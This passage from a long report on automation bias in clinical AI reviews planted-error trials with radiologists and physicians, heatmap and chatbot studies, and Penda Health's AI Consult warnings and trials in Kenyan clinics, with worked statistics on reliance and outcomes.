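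If two-thirds of users want a short answer and a third want a long one, any fixed length will disappoint somebody, even if every answer is correct. A model trained on the ratings would learn to give the short answers most users prefer. Engineers who treated each complaint as a fault could keep lengthening and shortening the answers indefinitely. Something similar happened in *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing*, a small usability study of an alert about throat infections. The first three participants found the alert's guidance unclear, so the designers added an explanation. The next group found it too wordy, so the designers shortened it.

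Trip Database plans to give a short answer by default and let users expand it, which should suit both readers who want brief answers and those who want more detail. Other complaints concerned real faults, such as confident answers based on thin evidence. Engineers need the comments to tell whether an answer was wrong or just too long for a particular reader.

### The cost of comments and the value of a reply

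If each of the 393,444 override comments at Mass General Brigham took ten seconds to type, writing them took about 1,100 hours in total, or less than two minutes per person over three and a half years. Staff spend an hour each working day reading the comments and up to another half hour on clinical review, which adds roughly 900 to 1,300 hours over the same period. The 15.7 million interruptive alerts probably took far more time, about 22,000 hours if each took five seconds to dismiss. On these assumptions, the comments would save as much time as they take if they helped to remove about one interruptive alert in ten. The typing and dismissal times are guesses, but the calculation suggests that the larger obstacle is finding people to read the comments, as smaller hospitals may not have a team to do it.

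Clinicians may also stop commenting if their comments seem to have no effect. Some respondents to *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic records, said that they had reported problems and seen no response or improvement. Respondents had reported about 70% of reliability incidents through formal channels but only 30% of usability incidents. The survey doesn't show that the lack of response discouraged them, though, because they may have thought the usability problems too minor to report.

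The teams at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt try to tell each person who comments what they found and what they will do about it. They say that users are often grateful and go on to mention other problems with the software. Antonescu and colleagues also count acknowledging feedback among their project's strengths. A reply may encourage people to report again, but neither project checked this by comparing later reporting by people who did and didn't get one. A hospital could do so by replying to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians who comment and counting the useful reports each half submits over the following year.

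## Physicians and radiologists given wrong AI advice

Clinicians can't comment on errors they miss, so researchers usually study these errors by giving doctors advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. They use cases with known answers and count how often the doctors follow the wrong advice.

### What a planted error can prove

An experiment can't measure automation bias unless some of the advice is wrong. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of emergency doctors looking for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, used only images on which the AI was right. The paper states that its results can't be used to assess automation bias.

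The conclusions researchers can draw from planting errors in AI advice depend on their comparison groups. In a hypothetical experiment, doctors get 70% of cases right on their own, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. The gap between correct and wrong advice is 35 percentage points, of which 20 are the benefit of correct advice and 15 are the harm from wrong advice. Without the unaided group, researchers could still show that doctors rely on the advice, but they couldn't separate the benefit from the harm or show that wrong advice is worse than none. To show that AI is especially misleading, they need a group that gets the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

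The same figures also help to decide whether the advice is worth having. Let *a* be the doctors' accuracy alone, *r* their accuracy with right advice, *w* their accuracy with wrong advice and *e* the share of advice that is wrong. Doctors do better with the advice than without it when

(1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × *w* > *a*, which means *e* < (*r* − *a*) ÷ (*r* − *w*)

In the invented experiment, the limit is 20 ÷ 35, or 57%. The advice could be wrong half the time and still raise the doctors' accuracy, if they relied on it to the same degree. Evidence that doctors follow wrong advice is therefore a reason to worry about the errors, but it isn't enough to decide whether to switch the system off.

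### Wrong categories on mammograms

Radiologists assign each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) a category on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to categorise 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

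| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestions were wrong. A department that checked its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would therefore not learn which of them could cope with its errors.

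The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it shows that radiologists relied heavily on the AI but not how they would have done without it. A later eye-tracking study compares the same radiologists with and without AI. Its test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 AI false negatives and 14 false positives (Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the cancers the AI missed, radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI, or about ten of the 14, and 39% with it, or five or six.

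Eye tracking showed that when the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists looked at that cancer less often and for less time, which may help explain their own misses. These were errors of omission, like those of Skitka's students. The study recommends setting the AI's alarm threshold so that it misses fewer cancers, but a lower threshold normally brings more false alarms.

AI false alarms mislead mainly less experienced readers, at least on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI marks for suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Some of the marks were false alarms on harmless variations. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very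 experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, though.

Experience with the particular task may matter more than years of practice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage radiology residents' accuracy on breast cancers. Advanced residents who had finished a dedicated rotation in breast imaging did about as well with misleading output as with correct output. Lack of skill probably explains some of the early-stage residents' errors, because they chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of the cancers even when the AI was right.

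### Do heatmaps help?

Dratsch has suggested several remedies, including displaying the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reaches its outputs, according to the website of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). A heatmap has a similar purpose. It colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output, so a radiologist can check whether they are relevant.

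AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 test of heatmaps led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammography examinations three times, with at least a month between sessions. They read them unaided, with an AI's suggested category, and with both the category and a heatmap. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step, making them wrong but plausible.

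In half of the altered readings, the radiologist saw the AI's category before deciding. In the other half, the radiologist answered first, then saw the AI's category and could revise the answer.

| When the radiologist saw the wrong category | Misled without a heatmap | Misled with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first answer | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

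Readers made about half as many biased decisions with heatmaps. The raw counts imply that the odds of being misled before deciding were 62% lower with heatmaps, but the statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, gives a reduction of 44%. On the examinations with unaltered advice, readers' accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, so they apparently didn't become suspicious of good advice as well.

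Answering before seeing the AI's advice gave almost no protection. This casts some doubt on the suggestion by Pesapane's team that a safer workflow may need an initial unaided read. The two rows don't measure quite the same thing, though, because the second counts only radiologists who abandoned a correct first answer.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because the 180 decisions behind each one came from only six people. There were two readers at each level of experience, so the difference between the juniors' 41.7% and the seniors' 30.0% before heatmaps could be due to one unusually careful senior. The heatmap round also seems to have come last for everybody. By then the readers had seen the same examinations twice and had spent a round working with the AI, and either could have made them harder to mislead. Giving half of the readers the heatmaps in the second round and removing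 them in the third would have helped to separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effects of repetition and practice.

Planting the errors may also have made the heatmaps seem more helpful than they would be with the model's own errors. The researchers altered the category but probably left the heatmap as the model had produced it, so the radiologist could notice that the two didn't match. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap highlights whatever led to the mistake. A radiologist might then see harmless tissue highlighted and find the error more convincing. Even with the heatmaps, between one in five and one in six of the altered categories led to a biased decision.

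In a study led by Susanne Gaube, another German group found that explanations are most useful to people with less expertise. Annotated AI advice on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians but helped radiologists only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

### A chatbot with planted errors

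*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that chatbots make automation bias more likely because they give diagnoses in confident prose, with reasons. The review found no study that had tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, shows that physicians can follow a chatbot's wrong advice even after training. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on chatbots, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the chatbot's unmodified recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration,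 reproduced by MedPath, the errors were meant to be subtle, but a trained doctor should be able to spot them.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the range of diagnoses considered, the use of evidence and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (uncertainty range about 8 to 20). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

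The 14-point difference probably understates the effect of each error, because only three of the flawed group's six cases came with wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the flawed group must have scored about 28 points lower on the three with errors.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether physicians with the flawed advice did worse than they would have with textbooks alone. The three good recommendations may have helped as much as the three bad ones hurt. Because both groups had the training, the trial also can't show whether it reduced the effect of the errors. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a specific remedy.

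Doctors' willingness to change their minds can also do a lot of good. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing shortness of breath and a "weird, tired feeling" after a walk. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care, and after each answer they got help from GPT-4 and could revise what they had written. For two questions the help was a prepared response, and for the other two they could ask the chatbot anything.

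Half of the physicians saw a white man play the patient and half saw a Black woman. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second. On the first question, only 12% of the physicians initially gave the right answer, full-dose aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Most chose an urgent stress test within two or three days.

No group reconsidered its answers without the chatbot, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. GPT-4 also had the advantage of a written summary that described the abnormal heart tracing, while the physicians had to read the tracing themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the patient's risk score fell in the same category either way.

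When the researchers gave ChatGPT the case again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, the same error that 62% of the physicians had made at the start. If physicians had consulted it then, its advice could have reinforced that error. Their openness to advice, which raised their scores in the experiment, would not have helped them and might have led some of the 12% who had the right answer to abandon it.

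### Would any wrong source mislead as much?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute that Qazi's trial demonstrates automation bias. They argue that any wrong information misleads, whatever its source. A doctor given a mislabelled blood test or a colleague's mistaken opinion would also do worse than a doctor given correct information. The trial can't settle this objection because nobody in it received the same errors from a human or a textbook.

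The errors harm patients either way, but the objection affects the choice of remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, training them to be more sceptical of AI should help. If they simply act on what they're told, as people must when they can't check everything, that scepticism would also lead them to reject good advice, and it would be better to make the advice more accurate or easier to check.

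Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, compared how 372 primary care physicians in Denmark responded to two sources that gave the same information with the same accuracy. Each physician read six descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection and estimated each patient's probability of infection. They then received a positive or negative result and estimated the probability again. Some physicians received results from a dipstick urine test, and others from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history and dipstick result.

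All of the physicians learned that their source detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one. These figures determine how much a result should change their estimate of the probability of infection. Among 200 patients, half of them infected, the source would give a positive result for 80 infected and 40 uninfected patients, so a positive result should raise the probability from 50% to 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. It would give a negative result for 20 infected and 60 uninfected patients, so a negative result should lower the probability to 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. A negative result should therefore change the estimate more than a positive one, and the label "AI" shouldn't make any difference.

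Physicians changed their estimates much less in response to the AI tool than to the dipstick, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. The dipstick moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI tool moved them by 7.6 points (41%) less. With the AI tool, 34.1% of physicians changed their estimate by less than three points in most of the cases, compared with 6.7% with the dipstick.

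Physicians who ignored the AI tool tended to write that they were sceptical of it or couldn't see how it worked. Their clinics used less technology on average than other clinics, but their antibiotic prescribing looked much the same. None of the physicians mentioned legal liability.

Physicians who did use the AI gave too little weight to its negative results, so they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. In a second round, everyone got both results, and some physicians learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account. For them the dipstick added no new information, but they changed their estimates almost exactly as much as physicians whose two results were independent. Physicians who count evidence twice like this would become too confident whenever an AI result repeats something they already know.

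Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, reported similar errors among professional radiologists, who gave too little weight to AI predictions and treated them as independent of what they had already seen. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance.

The Danish result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu insofar as it gives no sign that doctors find a claim more convincing because it comes from AI. But it doesn't refute the other experiments. The Danish AI tool came with a stated error rate that would make anybody cautious, while Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The Danish tool also answered only "positive" or "negative", without giving an argument as ChatGPT does. The dipstick was familiar and the AI tool was new, so doctors may have distrusted the tool partly because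 it was new. A third group given an unfamiliar laboratory test would have shown how much novelty mattered.

The average weight doctors give to AI advice can also hide two opposite problems. If a third of doctors ignore the AI and others accept what it tells them, the average may be too low while plenty of wrong advice still gets through. The radiologists in the eye-tracking study looked less at the places the AI hadn't marked, so they failed to gather evidence rather than weighing the AI's opinion against their own. The Danish physicians, by contrast, had all of their evidence on the page.

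### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Doctors who at first rely on a faulty AI system might learn that it is faulty once they see how their patients do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug whose effectiveness nobody had established. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels meant nothing. After each decision, the physician immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

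In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The correct effectiveness score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was therefore 50 for both groups. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct score was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
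| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels and went on believing them. In the second experiment they also credited a useless drug with curing people.

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look true. They gave the effective drug to far more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so at the programmed recovery rates, about 65% of those patients would have recovered, against 48% of the others. A physician who only watched which patients got better would have seen the AI's prediction come true. She also had only about three untreated patients, out of 30 labeled "highly sensitive", to compare with the treated ones.

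Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians struggled to learn from the evidence, which is a little harsh for the first experiment. On average, a physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the two groups' recovery rates could easily differ by 15 or 20 percentage points by chance, so a sensible person who began by trusting the labels would have had no strong reason to stop. The second experiment supports the conclusion better. With about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, a modest effect could be missed or could appear by chance, but a worthless drug can't easily look as effective as those scores imply.

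Neither experiment included a group given labels from a source other than an AI, so the labels themselves may have misled participants, regardless of their source. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among members of the public without explicitly presenting the classification as the work of an AI, which fits the view that wrong information misleads people in general. Vinas and colleagues also concede that deferring to the system may have been reasonable, because the disease was invented and participants had no medical knowledge of it to draw on. But the physicians had been told that the drug was still unproven, and their task was to judge its effectiveness.

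In practice, evidence from outcomes is usually slower to arrive and harder to interpret. A radiologist may not hear about a cancer she missed for a year or more, and a treated patient's recovery doesn't show what would have happened without treatment. Learning whether an AI's labels are right requires comparing similar patients whose doctors treated them differently, or checking the labels against an independent test, and individual doctors can rarely do either.

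Asking doctors how much they trust a system may not reveal how much they rely on it. In the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, and those ratings didn't predict how closely they followed the labels. Ratings of individual recommendations may be more informative. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, yet accepted half of the incorrect ones. They also rejected about one in six correct ones. A rating might therefore record a doubt that the clinician didn't act on, although the averages don't show that the people who accepted a particular error were the ones who doubted it.

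### From planted errors to real patients

These studies planted AI errors far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The system was wrong in 30% of the main set of mammograms in Dratsch's experiment, and the chatbot in Qazi's trial was wrong in half of the cases for one group. In the Milan study, half of the examinations showed cancer, which is rare in ordinary screening.

With a more accurate system, doctors would have fewer errors to follow, but in practice they could well follow a larger share of them than study participants do. A doctor who hasn't seen a mistake for a month has much less reason to check the advice than a participant who catches two or three blatant mistakes in an afternoon.

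The effect of wrong advice also depends on the kind of error. Researchers choose planted errors to be plausible and detectable, but a model's own errors may be neither. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images of the ear and could revise them after seeing an AI's recommendations. They corrected 384 initial errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones, a net gain of 338 correct diagnoses.

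The counts also imply that the AI disagreed with a clinician's correct initial diagnosis in between 41 and 46 cases. Clinicians abandoned the correct diagnosis in 13 of these, a little under a third, which is close to the rate in Milan before heatmaps. In the other 33 cases where clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, their initial diagnosis had matched the AI's recommendation, so following the AI can't explain those changes. Clinicians also rejected good advice, and their final diagnosis was wrong about two-thirds of the time when they went against the AI's recommendation.

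Nobody's health was at risk in these experiments, and a doctor with a real patient may take more care. She can also examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. But she may have less time than Qazi's physicians, who had an average of more than 12 minutes for each case and no other work to do. Outside the laboratory, doctors may also ignore both good and bad advice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of automation bias in a trial with real patients. The researchers compared the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. An automatic classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's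 text wholesale, but weak evidence about whether they accepted its errors, because accepting one wrong diagnosis in every fifty would barely change the overall pattern of a physician's notes.

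## Kenyan clinics: how clinicians responded to AI warnings

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and a year of supervised internship and often has no doctor to ask for a second opinion. Penda built AI Consult to provide that second opinion. A language model reads the patient's record while the clinician fills it in and warns her about possible mistakes. Unlike the planted-error trials, which tested how doctors respond to bad advice, Penda's studies cover real patients and mostly good advice, so they also show how often clinicians ignore advice they should have taken.

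*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the clinician leaves one of five fields (main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines). The model's instructions cover Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own practice, with examples of each level of concern. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can then overrule.

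OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the anaemia and recommended looking for the cause, perhaps with iron tests. The clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, but the final record lists no new tests. Following only part of the advice, as she did, was the most common response to AI Consult's red warnings.

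### Getting the warnings to work

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 consultations from that period. The reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' initial notes, yet clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of consultations. They also found potentially harmful advice in 115 of the AI's responses, and the final record at least partly reflected that advice in 67 of those cases.

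Clinicians in the same clinics were therefore ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice. The figure of 67 may overstate how often they accepted bad advice, because in about a third of the harmful responses the AI had left out an important diagnosis. If the clinician hadn't thought of that diagnosis either, it would be missing from the final record whether or not she read the response.

Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 responses and found none harmful. If 8% of responses had been harmful by the team's standard, the sample would almost certainly have included at least one. The two groups of reviewers probably disagreed about what counts as harmful, which is a good reason not to leave a safety audit to the organisation that runs the tool.

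The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit automatically, and Penda had to work out when to run the check. The team first considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Another early design caused a loop. When a clinician acknowledged a red warning about one part of the record, the software immediately checked the part she was still typing and produced another red warning because it was incomplete.

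Penda also adjusted the thresholds for each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still triggered a red warning, but the engineers relaxed the rules on patient history because clinicians were getting too many warnings about it. They added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

During the first month of live use, Penda collected clinicians' views through online surveys and virtual round tables. Further changes followed, and AI Consult's responses no longer called for tests the clinics didn't have or history they didn't routinely take. Staff also watched clinicians work at every clinic and found a fault that testing had missed. When many clinicians used the system at once, its advice arrived too late to be useful. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

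### The "left in red" rate

Penda tracked whether clinicians were acting on the warnings using the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check on at least one part of the record was red. If a clinician changes her plan after a red warning, the software checks it again, and a corrected plan usually gets yellow or green.

To get a comparison rate, Penda ran AI Consult in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access to it. The model checked their records and logged a colour, but the clinicians didn't see it. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made very little difference.

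Over the whole study, clinicians rated 12.5% of AI Consult's 155,450 responses, a very high response rate compared with hospital alerts, and 94.5% of the ratings were thumbs-ups. Even in the first two weeks, only about 13% were thumbs-downs. Clinicians evidently approved of a lot of the advice during a period when they often left the most serious warnings unresolved.

Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a high left-in-red rate can have several causes. The clinician may not have seen the warning, may have seen it without reading it, or may have read it and disagreed. In one case during the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red warnings weren't reliably visible then, and Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them.

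Some clinicians had good reasons to leave a warning red. One complained that AI Consult flagged injections even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Another said that its recommendations kept changing, so a clinician could fix one problem and still have a red warning. The rate of warnings left red can also fall without any change in care, because the model is given only the record. Typing in an examination finding may clear a warning about a missing examination.

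To test whether the colours were informative, Korom and colleagues compared them with the judgements of independent physicians who had read the same records. The table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error.

| Part of the record | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
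| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

A red warning was a useful sign of problems in the history, diagnosis and treatment, but not in tests. The physicians found no meaningful error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red.

The green ratings are more worrying, because reviewers found an error in a third of the treatments that had received a green tick. A clinician who takes the tick to mean that nothing is wrong could miss the problem, making what Skitka called an error of omission. Penda's safety reports include cases in which AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course. In one, a patient in the first trimester of pregnancy received a drug she shouldn't have had.

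### Ranking clinicians by their agreement with the software

Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings, found them generally sound, and tried to get clinicians to act on them. From March 2025, they told each clinician her left-in-red rate and her decile among colleagues. Many were surprised by where they ranked. Respected colleagues coached clinicians weekly, managers publicly praised those who used the tool well, and training sessions covered cases in which a red warning had improved a patient's care.

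The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed near 40% in the shadow group. Penda introduced the ranking and the coaching together, soon after making the software faster and more reliable, so it's hard to say how much the ranking contributed.

The left-in-red rate is a flawed target because it credits clinicians for clearing warnings whether or not the warnings are right, and counts well-judged refusals against them. By the end of the study, the best-ranked tenth of clinicians had a rate of zero. Nobody can keep a rate of zero for long without following some wrong warnings or wording notes to make them go away.

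Penda could have avoided this by having independent physicians judge a random sample of each clinician's red warnings, then crediting the clinician for following correct warnings and rejecting wrong ones. That would take more work than reading a number off a dashboard. But the ranking as it stood could train clinicians to over-rely on the AI, which would appear as progress in the left-in-red rate.

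### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without AI Consult between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. The study reports 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main period, after the coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

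OpenAI, which supplies the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. The raters did not know which group each visit belonged to, which is a good protection against favouritism. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but such disagreement mostly makes a real difference harder to detect.

A more serious weakness is that the physicians judged only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who always asks about allergies but records the answer only after a warning will look better to a rater without having changed her practice. This could explain much of the improvement in histories, but it explains the fall in wrong prescriptions less convincingly.

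When OpenAI's models rather than physicians rated the visits, the improvement looked larger, with one model finding 21.5% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had also prompted the clinicians' changes. Consultations were longer with AI Consult, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

The study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda failed to reach about 60% of patients for this follow-up.

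Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those whom raters judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. For example, a patient who wanted an antibiotic may be satisfied with one even if it was unnecessary.

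### A trial with patient outcomes

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether better records meant healthier patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They added no incentives to use the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

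The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of six experienced Kenyan family physicians then decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

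The panel also rated 2,000 of the clinicians' notes and preferred those written with AI Consult, which had about 70% higher odds of containing an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, uncertainty range 0.55 to 1.08). This difference was not statistically significant.

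Checks on particular treatments also found no clear gain. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the non-AI group received proper antibiotic treatment, which includes no antibiotic when none was needed. This group of patients was small, so the figures don't rule out a modest benefit, but they are some reason for caution about the better-rated treatment plans.

The trial was too small to detect a benefit of the size the 2025 study implied. If half of all treatment failures result from treatment errors, and AI Consult prevents 13% of those errors, failures would fall by about 6%, or six patients in a group of 4,700. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall of 50%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000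 people.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

AI Consult looks slightly harmful in the raw counts, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, but helpful after adjustment. This can happen when one group has a larger share of its patients in clinics where treatment often fails. For example, patients could do better with AI in each of two clinics but worse overall.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
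|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 44 of 1,400 (3.1%) | 35 of 1,400 (2.5%) |

Most of the patients in the AI group went to clinic A, where failures are common with or without the tool, and this outweighs the tool's benefit when the clinics are combined. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

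The real groups were just as uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it, compared with 90 and 585 at Pipeline. In the 2025 study, Penda had divided the clinicians within each clinic, which helps to prevent such imbalances, but this apparently wasn't done in the trial. Agweyu and colleagues don't report the number of failures at each clinic, so the uneven spread is a likely but unproven explanation for the reversal.

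The adjusted figure is the better estimate and was the trial's main analysis. It would still be wrong to tell patients that AI Consult cuts treatment failures by 23%, because the data are also compatible with a slight increase. In the paper, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. The statistical model moves each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so most would be expected to be in the same direction as that average, and the 14 are not separate confirmations.

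### What clinicians did with 1,000 red warnings

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The totals in this table are published, but the split within them comes from matching the counts in the trial's flow diagram to those totals.

| Panel's view of the warning | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
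|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| All (1,000) | 195 | 573 | 232 |

Clinicians followed 25 of the 42 bad warnings at least in part. They rejected 40% of the bad warnings and 22% of the appropriate ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But they fully followed about a fifth of each kind. These percentages are rough because there were only 42 bad warnings. "Partly followed" is also hard to interpret, since a clinician may have taken the one sensible suggestion in an otherwise bad warning.

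Under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance in these clinics. Clinicians rejected 206 appropriate warnings outright and carried out only part of another 532. Under-reliance dominated largely because only about 4% of warnings were bad, a far smaller share than in the planted-error trials. Such trials are therefore a poor guide to which kind of mistake doctors will make most often.

Penda's clinicians acted at least partly on 77% of red warnings, whereas hospital doctors override most ordinary alerts. The comparison is loose because the 77% includes warnings that clinicians only partly accepted.

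### Can a panel judge a clinician who saw the patient?

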